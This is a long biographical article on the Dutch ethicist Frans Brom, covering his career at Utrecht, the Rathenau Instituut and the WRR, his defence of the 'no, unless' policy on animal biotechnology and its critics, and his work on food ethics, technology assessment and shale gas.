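# Frans Brom: his career in ethics, technology assessment and Dutch policy advice

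## Who is Frans Brom, and what posts has he held?

Frans Brom (born 1963) is a Dutch ethicist who moved from university teaching to institutions that advise Dutch politicians on science and policy. Since August 2015 he has been secretary and director of the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises government and parliament on long-term questions. Before that he headed technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch public institute for research and debate on the social effects of science and technology. He is also a professor at Utrecht University, where he earned his doctorate in 1997.

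### Training and career

According to the WRR's profile of him, Brom took his degree in ethics at Amsterdam's Catholic Theological University and added legal philosophy as an extended minor at the city's Free University. His connection with Utrecht began in 1991, when he started there as a lecturer and researcher in ethics. He received his doctorate there six years later for a thesis on animal biotechnology as a moral problem, *Onherstelbaar verbeterd* (roughly, "improved beyond repair"). He was a lecturer at Utrecht for many years and has also held two chairs there.

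His later posts overlap, so a table shows them more clearly than a list. The dates come from the profile, a notice on his appointment in 2015, and the WRR's notice *Professorship for Frans Brom*, on the chair he took up in 2017.

| Years | Post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991–2007 | Lecturer and researcher in ethics | Utrecht University |
| 2004–2009 | Professor of Ethics of Life Sciences | Wageningen University |
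| 2007–2015 | Head of Technology Assessment | Rathenau Instituut |
| 2010–2015 | Professor of Ethics of Technology Assessment | Utrecht University |
| From 15 August 2015 | Secretary/director | WRR |
| From 1 May 2017 | Professor of Normativity of Scientific Policy Advice | Utrecht University |

Brom kept the Wageningen chair for about two years after leaving his Utrecht lectureship for the Rathenau Instituut. The Utrecht chair of 2010 was endowed and covered the same subject as his main job. The WRR's notice of his 2015 appointment also mentions earlier work at Tilburg University, without dates. The Crown made the 2015 appointment by Royal Decree, and Brom succeeded Wendy Asbeek Brusse, who left to direct the policy evaluation department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His present chair is in scientific policy advice, which is also the WRR's work, and he has held it alongside his WRR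 post from the start.

His early committee posts were close to the subject of his thesis. He sat on the board of COGEM, the Netherlands Commission on Genetic Modification, and chaired the Dutch bioethics association (NVBe). He was also secretary of EurSafe, the European Society for Agricultural and Food Ethics, and chaired the central research ethics advisory group of Unilever, the food and consumer goods company. An older version of the WRR's profile shows that in 2016, after his move there, he was still chairing the NVBe and also chaired a committee on trend analysis that COGEM and the Health Council of the Netherlands ran in association with the WRR.

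By June 2026 Brom's listed side posts had shifted towards research policy. They included the programme committee of the National Science Agenda at NWO, the Dutch research funder, and an academic group attached to the Sustainable Industry Lab. As in 2016, he was also listed on the editorial board of an online journal for policy research and the board of experts of a foundation concerned with integrity in organisations.

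### The Rathenau Instituut and technology assessment

The Rathenau Instituut, which Brom joined in 2007, dates from 1986 and is based in The Hague. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) is administratively responsible for it, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a profile by the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, to which the institute belongs. That link still held in November 2026, when Boer & Croon's vacancy notice *Directeur Bedrijfsvoering (DANS, Rathenau, KITLV en NIDI)* advertised for one operations director to serve the institute and three other KNAW institutes.

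Its purpose is to inform politicians and the public about the impact of science, technology and innovation, partly through research and partly by organising public discussion. Its founding rules also give it a specific task towards the Dutch parliament. According to EPTA, it had a staff of a little over fifty in 2021 and 2022, including physicists, engineers, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists.

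Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform political decisions and public debate. Suppose shops want to install cameras that recognise faces. An engineer can measure how often the cameras mistake one person for another. Someone doing technology assessment would want that figure too, but would also ask who is harmed by a mistake, whether existing law covers the practice, and what parliament could still change before the cameras become widespread.

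The institute renews its work programme every two years, after consulting a broad range of groups in society. Its four themes for 2021 and 2022 were the digital society, "making perfect lives", the democratic information society, and the health of the science system itself. Parliament is a principal audience for the work.

### The WRR and long-term policy advice

The WRR is ten years older. Its founding act of 30 June 1976, published in the Dutch law gazette, the Staatsblad, as *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), replaced a provisional council with a permanent one. According to the preamble, the government needed a systematic supply of information about developments that could affect society in the longer term in order to make policy well.

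The act therefore gives the council three tasks. The council must provide scientifically grounded information about such developments, which includes warning in good time of contradictions and bottlenecks, defining the major policy problems and setting out alternatives. It must develop a framework that helps the government set priorities and keep its policies consistent. It must also propose remedies for structural weaknesses in futures research and long-term planning, both inside and outside government.

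The Crown appoints the council's five to eleven members, including the chair, for five years and may reappoint them once for a consecutive term. The prime minister nominates them with the cabinet's agreement. Under the 1976 text, the chair works full time and the other members give at least two days a week. The council may consult experts directly and set up committees, and government services must supply the information it needs.

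The council chooses its own subjects. *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (1998), an amendment published in the Staatsblad, lets it adopt and change its work programme after consulting the prime minister, who first hears the cabinet's views. The amendment does not mention the prime minister's approval. It also exempts the WRR from the general law on Dutch advisory bodies.

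The council sends its reports to the government through the prime minister, who has to tell the council what the cabinet thought of them. The council can then ask the cabinet for a hearing. It publishes the reports once the cabinet has taken note of them, apart from anything that must stay secret. The founding act mentions only reports to the government, but in its entry in a directory of science advice organisations, INGSA's *Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid*, the WRR now describes its task as advising both the Dutch government and parliament.

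Other Dutch councils advise on a single policy area, and planning agencies with direct links to the ministries supply analyses and projections. According to the WRR's *National/international context*, the WRR takes questions that span sectors and concentrates on the overall direction of policy. This is the main difference from the work Brom had managed before. Technology assessment starts from a technology and traces its effects on society, whereas long-term policy advice starts from a problem of government, which may not involve technology. The WRR's *News* for 2026 includes a report on trade and innovation under geoeconomic pressure, a book on the pension and budget risks of an ageing Europe, and a new project on democracy in the "grey zone" between war and peace. The two kinds of work overlap when a technology is large enough to become a problem for government as a whole, as in the WRR's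 report on AI.

### What the secretary/director decides

At the WRR, the council produces the advice and the director runs the office that supports it, whereas a director usually runs an organisation and answers for what it produces. The post of secretary is older than the founding act, since an early WRR report from the years of the provisional council already lists a secretary as head of the office.

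Article 7 of the 1976 act in the Staatsblad gives the council an office, led by a secretary, to assist it in its work. The Crown appoints the secretary on the nomination of the prime minister, but the act does not make the secretary a member of the council. The WRR's *Deskundige Overheid* (July 2025) likewise lists Brom separately as secretary in its opening pages, after the ten council members, including Corien Prins as chair and Mathieu Segers, who had died.

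The *Organisatiebesluit van het Ministerie van Algemene Zaken* (2018), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, sets out the structure of the prime minister's ministry. The ministry includes the WRR's office but not the council itself. A "secretaris/directeur" leads the office, which supports the council and its members in preparing and completing reports to the government.

*Besluit van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken, van 1 januari 2020* (2019), a decree on delegated powers published in the Staatscourant, shows most clearly what that leadership covers. Under the decree, the head of each service in the ministry, including the WRR's office, manages that service's staff, organisation, money and equipment. The head can plan staffing and commit funds within limits that others set. The ministry's secretary-general, its highest civil servant, fixes the number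 of posts and, together with the finance director, approves the annual plan and budget. The head of service accounts to the secretary-general for the spending. The secretary-general also decides on reorganisations and on severance payments and compensation of €25,000 or more.

One decision made under these rules shows the kind of thing the director decides. In the *Besluit doorverlening mandaat, volmacht en machtiging Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid 2020*, published in the Staatscourant in 2019 and in effect from the start of 2020, Brom allowed the office's head of communication and support to use his management powers when he was absent or in matters he had entrusted to that person. He kept disciplinary measures and dismissals for himself. He signed the decision on behalf of the prime minister, as the rules on delegated powers require.

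His predecessor, Asbeek Brusse, had signed a similar document, the Staatscourant's *Besluit van de secretaris/directeur van de Wetenschappelijke Raad voor het Regeringsbeleid* (2011), which passed some decisions on hiring, suspension and pay to two managers, each for their own staff. Of the director's formal powers, those over staff probably have the most bearing on the content of the advice, because whoever manages the research fellows has some say in what expertise the council can draw on. In January 2026 the WRR's *Office* listed 25 people, including seventeen research fellows, not counting a junior researcher.

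In an older brochure, the WRR calls itself a "working council", meaning that its members lead the research and write the reports themselves, with support from the academic staff. The council also adopts the work programme, so the secretary/director has no formal power to choose a subject or settle a recommendation. He may still have personal influence in discussions, as a professor who works with the council year after year, but that would need separate evidence. His name in the front of a WRR report does not prove that he wrote it or agreed with every line.

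### The post in December 2026

Brom very probably still holds the WRR post, although the evidence is indirect. The staff list of January 2026 gives his title as "Council Secretary and Director of the WRR Office", and the WRR still carried his profile in June. On 19 November, the six most recent items in the WRR's *News*, which went back to April, did not mention a successor. This is some evidence that he has not been replaced, because the WRR published a notice when he took over in 2015.

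On 30 October 2026 the cabinet approved the appointment of Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, as the new chair of the WRR, according to the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR* (2026). Prins leaves in January 2027 after ten years, and Schoenmaker starts on 1 February, keeping his Rotterdam professorship for one day a week.

The 1976 act sets five-year terms for the council's chair and members but none for its secretary. Neither Prins's departure as chair nor the end of the council's current term on 31 December 2027 would by itself end Brom's appointment as secretary.

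## What did Brom argue about animal biotechnology and food?

In his 1997 thesis, *Onherstelbaar verbeterd*, Brom defended the Dutch "no, unless" policy, which banned biotechnological procedures on animals unless a minister licensed them after an ethical review. He argued that a liberal state may restrict researchers in this way to preserve a shared morality about animals, and that judging applications one by one helps that morality develop. In his later work on food, he returned to the problem of how people who disagree about a technology can still discuss it and trust one another.

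### How the "no, unless" policy worked

Much of the public unease behind the policy centred on a bull called Herman. In 1990 the Leiden firm Gene Pharming inserted a foreign gene into his genome, hoping that his daughters' milk would contain human lactoferrin, a protein thought to fight infections. In *A calf is born*, Theune (2001) reconstructed the debate that followed. It lasted almost nine years and focused on what people do to animals, whereas earlier debates on modified micro-organisms had been about human safety.

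From 1 April 1997, researchers needed a licence from the agriculture minister to make transgenic animals, to clone animals or to give them substances produced by biotechnology. The minister could grant one only if the procedure had no unacceptable consequences for the animals' health or welfare and there were no ethical objections to it.

In one late case, the university medical centre in Utrecht applied on 12 March 2009 to modify mice to study how a checkpoint in cell division affects tumour growth. The minister sent the application to an expert committee, the Commissie Biotechnologie bij Dieren, whose members came from fields such as ethics, animal behaviour, veterinary medicine and social science. The committee's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2009* (2010), records the application and describes the ethical test. The members first asked how much the research mattered to science and society.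 They then looked for realistic alternatives, and would have stopped there and given a negative opinion if they had found one. Next they estimated the harm to the animals' health, welfare and integrity, and finally they weighed that harm against the purpose of the research.

The committee gave its opinion on 12 May. The minister turned it into a draft decision, which anyone could inspect and object to, and a public hearing followed on 2 September. Citizens objected, and the committee replied on 11 November without changing its opinion. The minister made the final decision on 9 December, almost nine months after the application. Organisations that still disagreed could appeal to a specialised court.

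### Brom's part in shaping the policy

For several years the Centre for Bioethics and Health Law in Utrecht seconded Brom to the agriculture ministry to help design its policy on ethics, animals and biotechnology. In *Hoe liberaal is 'nee, tenzij'?*, a critical review of Brom's thesis, Henk van den Belt writes that Brom used to joke to the civil servants that the ministry was his laboratory and they were his laboratory animals. The centre's director, the theologian Egbert Schroten, became chair of the licensing committee.

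In 1996, before the committee started work, some researchers complained that "integrity" was an empty word and useless as a test. Schroten asked a group of outside experts, led by Brom, to make the term concrete and draw up a framework for the review. The committee based its four criteria (purpose, alternatives, integrity, and health and welfare) on the group's proposal.

Brom was therefore defending rules he had helped to write, and van den Belt found him too much a participant and not enough of an observer. His involvement is a reason to look elsewhere for evidence of how well the policy worked, but it does not make the argument for the policy wrong. In 2025 Brom returned to the subject with an article on the professional roles ethicists take on in animal welfare policy, listed in PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications.

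### The argument of the thesis

Brom started from the place of animals in public morality, the moral views that a society shares and builds into its laws. The law once banned cruelty to animals because it offended public decency. People gradually came to believe that animals deserve protection for their own sake, and by the 1990s hardly anyone in the Netherlands disputed that animals have "intrinsic value". Brom took this to mean that animals are proper objects of moral concern. People who keep animals take away their ability to look after themselves, and so become responsible for their welfare.

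Brom set out six principles for judging what people do to animals. Doing no harm, doing good and respecting integrity concern the animal directly. The other three are precaution, sustainability and democratic control. He thought the common complaint that biotechnology is "unnatural" failed in that form, but he used the last three principles to preserve what was reasonable in it.

Ordinary disputes about farming and animal experiments did not threaten the shared morality. Both sides talked about welfare and discomfort, and disagreed at most about how much weight to give each value. Biotechnology was different because it shapes animals that do not yet exist. Breeders and researchers had always used animals as instruments, but now they could also design them as instruments. Many people used the idea of integrity to explain what troubled them about this, while university and industry researchers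 mostly saw no need for a criterion beyond welfare. Brom feared that those who had to interpret and apply the law would split into two hostile camps.

He wanted to justify the policy within political liberalism, which demands very strong reasons for any limit on freedom. Liberals usually offer two such reasons. Under the harm principle, the state may restrict people to stop them harming others. Brom thought this would apply to animals only if they had moral rights, and he did not want to claim that they do. Under the offence principle, the state may protect people from things that deeply offend them, but Brom held that this covers only direct, unwanted confrontation, and nobody has to look at a modified mouse in a closed laboratory.

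His argument about harm is open to question, because one can count an animal's suffering as harm without giving the animal rights. But the harm principle would still support only the part of the licence that dealt with health and welfare. It would not cover a procedure that damages an animal's integrity without causing it discomfort, which was the kind of case that divided people.

Brom appealed instead to a collective good. He saw the way a society treats animals as a feature of that society, which citizens value as its members and not for anyone's private interests. No citizen can bring it about alone. Brom argued that if such a good is in danger, the state may create the conditions for it to survive and develop, but cannot decide in advance where that development will lead. He also saw a threat to social peace, which van den Belt thought somewhat exaggerated.

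This is why Brom preferred reviewing cases to drawing up a list of forbidden acts. The review had to produce what he called "new morality", as experts, applicants and the public worked out which procedures they could accept and why. He expected all of them to take part with that aim. In the thesis he criticised both the Dierenbescherming, the Dutch animal protection society, and a sceptical molecular biologist named Plasterk for acting too strategically.

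### Does integrity belong to the animal?

Integrity can mean that an animal is whole, or that it can function as its species normally does. Brom found neither meaning sufficient, and concluded that the word refers more to "how we think an animal ought to be". Van den Belt objected that if integrity depends on our image of the animal, a transgenic mouse violates a cultural norm, much as unclean animals did for the Israelites in the anthropologist Mary Douglas's reading of the Bible. He doubted that Brom would accept this consequence, and thought it made integrity a very awkward test for granting a licence.

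The objection is strong against anyone who treats integrity as a biological fact. It is weaker against Brom's political argument, which relies on a morality that citizens share and doesn't require integrity to be something biologists can measure. But Brom also said that animals deserve protection for their own sake, and a standard based on human expectations fits badly with that.

Five years later he conceded part of the point. In "Brave New Birds" (2002), Bernice Bovenkerk, Brom and Babs van den Bergh imagined lumps of living chicken flesh, genetically engineered to do nothing but lay eggs. Many people feel that making them would be wrong, and animal ethicists use the concept of integrity to explain why. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the three concluded that the concept cannot do everything its supporters want, but has enough content to make reasoned argument possible. This conclusion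 is compatible with van den Belt's cultural reading and denies only that such a reading ends the discussion. Bovenkerk has kept to this position, arguing that the debate on modified animals should go beyond welfare even where a modification does the animal no harm (Louwerens, *Animal dilemmas*).

In the official evaluation, *Evaluatie van het Besluit Biotechnologie bij Dieren*, Meijer, Pikker and colleagues (2005) studied the fourteen of the committee's roughly two hundred cases in which members had disagreed. Integrity played a part in five of them. In one, from 1998, Amsterdam researchers wanted to use transgenic mice to study how the chambers of the heart form. All the members agreed that the work would seriously damage the integrity of at least some animals, but they split over whether it was important enough to justify that. At least in that case, then, they agreed on how to apply the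 word "integrity", so the complaint that it was empty went too far. Verhoog (2007), in *The tension between common sense and scientific perception of animals*, suggests that laboratory researchers may have found the word empty because scientific experiments leave out the values with which people look at animals in daily life.

### May a liberal state promote a public morality?

Van den Belt was surprised that Brom presented his argument as a liberal one. Liberals also worry about social peace, but they try to keep it by moving rival ideas of the good life into the private sphere, and they cite the religious wars of the seventeenth century as a warning. They think it is dangerous for a government to set out to develop a public morality. Brom acknowledged that the process might end in "real plurality" instead of agreement, and van den Belt asked what would then happen to social peace.

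He also pointed out that Brom's definition of a collective good is too broad. It would include a society that honours the commands of Moses, Jesus or Muhammad, because believers value such a society as members and cannot create it alone. A liberal would still refuse to enforce it.

This seems right as a criticism of the definition, and Brom would need another reason why animals belong in public law and religious observance does not. He could argue that animals can suffer from what others do in private, but this leads back to the harm principle, which he had set aside. Van den Belt has a difficulty too, because if neither harm nor offence can justify the licence for the reasons Brom gave, they cannot easily justify ordinary laws against cruelty either, and few liberals want to repeal those. He would have to extend the harm principle to animals or accept some shared morality in law, and he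 did not say which.

Brom does not seem to have answered the review directly. The closest he came was "Legislation on ethical issues" (2000), an article he co-wrote. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the traditional debate on whether the state may enforce morality is increasingly inadequate. That debate assumes that clear moral norms already exist and that citizens will follow them once they are law. If a new technology arrives before there is a clear norm, there is nothing yet to enforce, and lawmaking becomes part of the search for one. This helps to explain why Brom did not see himself as imposing a morality, although the ban still applied to researchers while they waited for a licence.

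### Legal certainty and "yes, if"

Van den Belt's most practical objection was that the researcher, as an applicant, became the plaything of an unclear process. Liberals want the state to say beforehand exactly what it forbids, but under "no, unless" applicants faced an ethical test with unsettled criteria, because the test was also meant to help produce the morality behind those criteria.

The minister acknowledged from the start, in Staatscourant (1997), that the burden of the long procedure fell mainly on applicants, but justified it by the importance and sensitivity of the decisions. The minister considered the burden disproportionate for projects already under way and wanted to end the uncertainty quickly.

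In practice, the outcome soon became easy to predict. Meijer and colleagues found that the committee was unanimously in favour of a licence in more than 90 per cent of cases. In the files from March 1999 to September 2003, it gave only two negative opinions, both because the research did not concern a condition that caused severe suffering or death. The minister followed the committee every time, even when it was divided. Timing was harder to predict, since many procedures ran past six months while the committee put further questions to the researchers. The committee and the ministry never turned their decisions into general norms, and van den Belt's objection was to this lack of rules.

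He proposed replacing "no, unless" with "yes, if", as several researchers had urged at a Rathenau Instituut hearing on cloning. He argued that the change was smaller than it looked, because the two phrases are logically equivalent once the condition is properly specified. For example, "no, unless the animals stay healthy" allows the same experiments as "yes, if the animals stay healthy".

The logic holds, but the two phrases can still have different effects when nobody yet knows whether the condition is met. Under "no, unless", the researcher waits until the minister is satisfied, whereas "yes, if" suggests that work may go ahead until someone shows a problem. A precise condition does not remove this difference, because people can agree on the words "stay healthy" without knowing how a new line of mice will turn out. Van den Belt was right, though, that much of the contrast came from leaving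 the ethical condition open. Brom did this deliberately, and its value depended on whether the procedure produced the moral insight he expected.

### What became of the policy

The evidence on that is mixed. Meijer and colleagues concluded that the policy had improved understanding of what is ethically acceptable and strengthened the moral position of animals, mainly by making attention to them explicit and unavoidable. Brom advised the Utrecht University team, but they kept him out of the interviews and analysis because of his involvement in the field.

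Their detailed findings are less favourable. The hearings drew ten to twenty people at first and later usually fewer than ten, most of them regulars. The same arguments kept returning, and committee members recognised the description of the hearings as a "ritual dance". Everyone had started to think about what would stand up in court. Opponents appealed thirty times and judges annulled three decisions, but the appeals were mostly about formal defects. The process fell far short of the open search for a shared morality that Brom had hoped for, which suggests that a legal procedure with winners and losers is poorly suited to such a search.

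The policy was also rarely applied to the cases that had made it necessary, because few of the successors to Herman that people had worried about appeared. Almost every application came from medical research, usually on mice or rats. By 2002 the government had received only one application for another purpose, in agriculture (Staatsblad, 2002).

From 1 January 2010 the minister exempted biomedical research from the licence requirement. In the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2009), the minister explained that the policy had achieved its purpose. The reviews had shown that such research is acceptable if its importance to society outweighs the disadvantages for the animals, and there was nothing new to learn from further licences. The minister also said that the committees already reviewing animal experiments could assess this research on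 their own. Other uses still needed a licence. The licensing committee had proposed a narrower exemption in 2005 and warned that a broad one might cover the cloning of monkeys. The minister chose the broad version, and the committee was, in Schroten's phrase, "put to sleep".

Van den Belt had written that if the policy was finished, Brom's thesis would have been for nothing. That is too harsh, because according to the minister, twelve years of reviewing cases had settled a question, which is roughly what Brom wanted the procedure to do. But the answer, that important medical research can justify harm to animals, was hardly new. The change also made review less open to the public, because the animal experiment committees deliberated in confidence.

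### Food, trust and ethical tools

Brom's work on food addressed similar disagreements in an area where everyone is a consumer. In a 2000 article, he objected to the use of "consumer concerns" as a catch-all for worries about food safety, effects on animals and the environment, and moral objections to genetic modification itself. He proposed separating three kinds of concern and interpreted them as signs of lost trust. The distinction matters in practice because a safety test can reassure someone who fears illness, but not someone who thinks the modification is wrong.

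"From trust to trustworthiness" (2006), which he wrote with others, carried this further. After a series of food scandals, governments and companies had mostly tried to win back trust by informing consumers about risks. According to the article's abstract on PhilPeople, this approach was too narrow. The alternative, as the title indicates, was for the food sector to ask whether it deserves trust. In 2004 he had also written about the trade conflicts between Europe and America over growth hormones and genetically modified food. He argued that these were hard to settle as purely economic disputes because food is closely tied to social and cultural identity. His thesis had similarly treated a way of life as something that citizens may value together.

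Brom returned to the harm principle in "Beyond the Prevention of Harm" (2009), written with Franck Meijboom and two others. They examined European policy on animal diseases, under which governments may have a farmer's animals killed to stop an infection spreading. They found that preventing harm to others is a less straightforward justification for this policy than it appears, because farmers and other groups make conflicting claims about the risks they impose on each other.

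By 2007 Brom was looking for ways to organise such discussions without a licence at stake. With M. Deblonde and R. de Graaff he reviewed a toolkit from a European research project that was meant to help food companies discuss moral questions within the food chain. In the same year Volkert Beekman and Brom introduced a special issue on "ethical tools", methods to support systematic public deliberation about agricultural biotechnology. In their abstract on PhilPeople they argue that such tools can help liberal democracies cope with the questions that genetic modification raises. The aim is close to that of the thesis, but these tools only support deliberation and are not a test anyone must pass before starting an experiment. They therefore avoid van den Belt's complaint about legal certainty, but they give participants no power over the decision.

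## What did Brom do at the Rathenau Instituut?

During his eight years at the institute, Brom ran its technology assessment department under the director, Jan Staman. With Rinie van Est, the department's research coordinator, he described technology assessment as both an analytic and a democratic practice. He also co-wrote the conclusions of a report on shale gas that was meant to apply this view. He gave talks on digital technology, but colleagues wrote the institute's best-known report on the subject during those years.

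### Analysis and democracy

Brom and van Est set out their view in a 2012 encyclopedia article, "Technology Assessment: Analytic and Democratic Practice". *Breaking the myth of neutrality* (Delvenne and Parotte, 2018) quotes a passage that presents the field's history as a series of attempts to address the "democratic deficits" in how modern societies manage technology.

The United States made the first of these attempts in 1972, when it set up the Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress unbiased information. Drawing on the 2012 article, van Est, Nentwich and colleagues (2016) explain in *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* that the office was meant to reduce the executive's advantage over the legislature on technological change and so strengthen representative democracy. When European countries followed in the 1980s, the Danes and the Dutch also saw a gap between politicians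 and the wider public, and their institutes began to organise public debates. Interest in such methods grew in the 1990s because politicians had to make difficult choices on uncertain evidence and wanted public consent. Around 2000, politicians began to ask for proof that involving citizens had any effect.

For the analytic half, researchers must provide information that members of parliament from any party can trust, so they must be independent of outside interests and not favour one set of values. For the democratic half, they must bring in people and questions that ministers or experts have left out.

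These demands can conflict. Suppose a ministry asks whether a technology is safe, while many citizens want to know whether the country needs it. Researchers who answer only the ministry's question may do precise work that misses what people are arguing about. If they widen the question, they take a position on what the decision is about, and anyone who preferred the narrower question can accuse them of bias.

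Brom seems to have been aware of the tension, judging by the title of a talk he gave in April 2012, "Trustworthy & controversial: TA as analytic and democratic process". He gave it in Washington at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Utrecht University includes the talk in *Prof. dr. Frans Brom*, a list of his talks and meetings. The title of another talk that year was a question, in Dutch, about whether technology assessment still concerns the citizen.

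The institute also had to divide its effort between parliament and the public. In the Rathenau Instituut's 2013 annual report (*Jaarverslag 2013*), chair Gerdi Verbeet wrote that education minister Bussemaker had urged it to invest more in serving parliament. Verbeet promised that the institute would do so from 2014.

### Ethical debate in Europe, India and China

In 2015, Brom and three co-authors published a book chapter comparing how Europe, India and China include ethical debate in their science policy. The chapter came out of a European research project for which Brom and his colleague Virgil Rerimassie had described the Dutch ethics bodies.

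The chapter argues that all three regions want science and technology to produce innovations that meet society's needs. In Europe, however, public debate on the subject has become "ethicized". People argue more often and more intensely about the ethics of new technologies, and they need no expertise in science or ethical theory to take part. The main example is the dispute over genetically modified crops, which Brom knew well from his earlier work.

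The authors divide the work of ethics into three tasks. Ethical governance enforces standards that people already share, such as rules against research fraud and for protecting human subjects. Ethical deliberation deals with issues that are still open, and ethical reflection examines the values behind both. The regions differ most in deliberation. European advisory bodies give early warning when a technology may threaten rights or social values. In 2014, for instance, the Dutch senate asked the government to build ethics into its innovation policy because converging technologies might affect privacy and citizenship. In India, ethical debate is part of setting the research agenda, with an emphasis on access, equity and inclusion. The authors think Europe could learn from this, and India and China from Europe's early warnings.

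China's experience shows why a country might want such warnings. In August 2009 its agriculture ministry approved safety certificates for two kinds of genetically modified rice and one of maize, before any broad debate had taken place. A large public backlash followed after Greenpeace publicised the decision, and in March 2010 a group of scholars called in an open letter for a halt to commercial planting.

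The comparison between Europe and India is uneven because the chapter describes institutions for Europe but relies mainly on policy statements for India. The authors concede that few studies have checked whether the promises of inclusion were kept. The political scientist Abels and the sociologist Bora argue that ethicization makes controversies over technology even more complex. When people treat a dispute as a conflict of values, new facts may do little to settle it. According to the chapter, an ethics committee contributes to public debate only if it gives its advice publicly, so that others can challenge its arguments.

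### The shale gas project

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in rock, which drillers crack with water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. Around 2010 the Dutch government granted the drilling company Cuadrilla concessions for test drilling at two sites, Boxtel in the south and the Noordoostpolder, an area of reclaimed land. The Ministry of Economic Affairs expected little more resistance than ordinary gas had caused, but opposition was stronger, and in June 2011 the ministry had to announce a moratorium.

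The ministry then commissioned an engineering firm, Witteveen+Bos, to study the safety and environmental risks. The study did not cover the risks at particular sites or whether the country needed the gas. A feedback group of local authorities, residents, environmentalists, water companies and the gas industry followed the work. On 25 June 2013 the environmental organisation Milieudefensie, three provinces and two municipalities fell out with the ministry because it would show them the draft results only in confidence, and the group partly broke up.

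By then the Rathenau Instituut had been working on its own study for two months. *Samen winnen*, edited by de Vries, van Est and van Waes, combined a media analysis, interviews and two local case studies. The title means "winning together", and *winnen* is also the Dutch word for extracting gas. The editors found 413 newspaper articles on shale gas from 2010 to December 2012, and another 415 in the first half of 2013. Besides the risks, the press discussed what the gas would mean for the country's energy supply and whether local people would accept it.

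The case studies revealed local details that a general study of risk would miss. Water use, a common worry about shale gas, would not be a problem for test drilling at either site. But Boxtel lies near geological faults, and the planned well is close to a railway and a data centre of Rabobank, one of the largest Dutch banks. People at both sites worried about drinking water, and in the Noordoostpolder there was also concern about the reputation of the area's potatoes.

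The report also includes an interview with Willem Jan Atsma, a doctor and epidemiologist who founded a protest group near Boxtel. Atsma recalled having questions at first but no fixed objection to test drilling. That changed when Cuadrilla demanded that *Gasland*, a film critical of the industry, not be shown at an information evening. The company later gave way, but Atsma had already concluded that something was wrong. His account is one opponent's memory, but it fits the report's argument that officials and companies can create resistance by how they handle criticism.

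Brom contributed mostly at the end. The Utrecht list records a discussion with major stakeholders on 22 August 2013 and another with public administrators on 1 September, both in The Hague. The report was printed in August and came out on 5 September, according to *Shale gas extraction*, a notice from the engineering society KIVI for a lecture on the report. The meetings therefore probably served to test or present its conclusions, and can have had little effect on the research. Brom wrote the closing chapter with de Vries and van Est. *Broadening the debate on shale gas* (van Waes, de Vries and colleagues, 2014) is an edited English version of the report, with Brom as fourth author.

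In these texts Brom and his colleagues list four ways governments usually try to find a place for something that people do not want nearby. They ignore potential opposition, overrule local policy, inform worried citizens about the risks, or offer compensation. The Dutch government had mostly used the first two, which tend to produce more opposition.

The authors made four recommendations:

- The ministry should treat its risk study as the start of a political debate about whether the country needs shale gas.
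- The government should explain what role gas can play on the way to a carbon-neutral energy supply in 2050.
- It should give provinces and municipalities more influence, since under the Mining Act the minister decides on what happens deep underground.
- It should treat test drilling as a social experiment as well as a technical one, and agree safety conditions, liability and claim funds with local parties beforehand.

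They did not expect everyone to agree. In a footnote they cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy should turn enemies into opponents who respect each other. On this "agonistic" view, a decision can be democratic without a broad consensus, provided people had a real chance to mobilise different points of view. In his thesis, by contrast, Brom had hoped that a review procedure would help a shared morality develop.

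The report also gives a more practical reason for listening to critics, which fits less well with Mouffe. According to the report, openness helps a government answer its opponents effectively and so reduce resistance, and quick decisions become harder without it. A protester could fairly ask whether the government is listening to change its plans or to get them through. The report allows for both, though a ministry under time pressure would probably listen mainly to get its plans through.

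Events partly supported the authors' view. The ministry's study found the risks manageable and the minister concluded that companies could extract the gas safely, but local opposition grew. By July 2013, 49 municipalities had declared themselves free of shale gas, and by the following year 170 out of 403 had done so. The technical study had clearly failed to settle the matter. A broader debate might not have done better, because some opponents may not have wanted drilling near their homes on any terms.

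Boot (2013) called the report excellent in *Kansen voor schaliegas in Nederland*, a column on the website of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. Boot compared its approach with earlier advice on gas under the Wadden Sea, in which a committee had proposed allowing extraction "with a hand on the tap", with part of the proceeds going to nature and the regional economy.

### Digital technology

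Brom's talks also covered digital subjects. In November 2012 he gave a talk to the Dutch medical association, "To tweet or to meet", about doctors, patients and social media. In March 2013 he spoke at a technology assessment conference in Prague about "the precoded web and the way it shapes our behaviour", apparently meaning that choices built into websites and software steer what people do online. In November 2013 he spoke at an education conference in Rotterdam about the ethics of learning analytics, the use of data about students to follow and improve their learning.

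The Utrecht list gives only titles and dates, so it shows what interested him but not what he argued. It also gives little evidence that he turned away from his older subjects. Of its 24 entries for 2012 and 2013, three have clearly digital titles and three have shale gas in the title. Others concern genetically modified organisms, synthetic biology, embryo selection and drugs for healthy people. The list has no entries between 2003 and 2012, so he may have spoken on digital technology earlier.

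The subject was an old one for the institute, too. Its namesake, the physicist G.W. Rathenau, had chaired a committee set up in 1978 to study the social effects of microelectronics, and the committee's advice contributed to the institute's founding. During Brom's years, the technology came closer to the body and to behaviour. "Intimate Technology" (2014), which van Est wrote with the assistance of Rerimassie, Ira van Keulen and Gaston Dorren, is about this change. In Dutch it is the Rathenau Instituut's *Intieme Technologie*.

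Van Est argued that information technology was becoming intimate, and called this an "intimate-technological revolution". It offered opportunities to the Netherlands, with its strong electronics and creative industries, but also affected fundamental rights such as privacy, bodily integrity, and freedom of thought and conscience. Brom headed the department at the time and the argument is close to his field, but he is not named as an author, so the report cannot be treated as a statement of his views.

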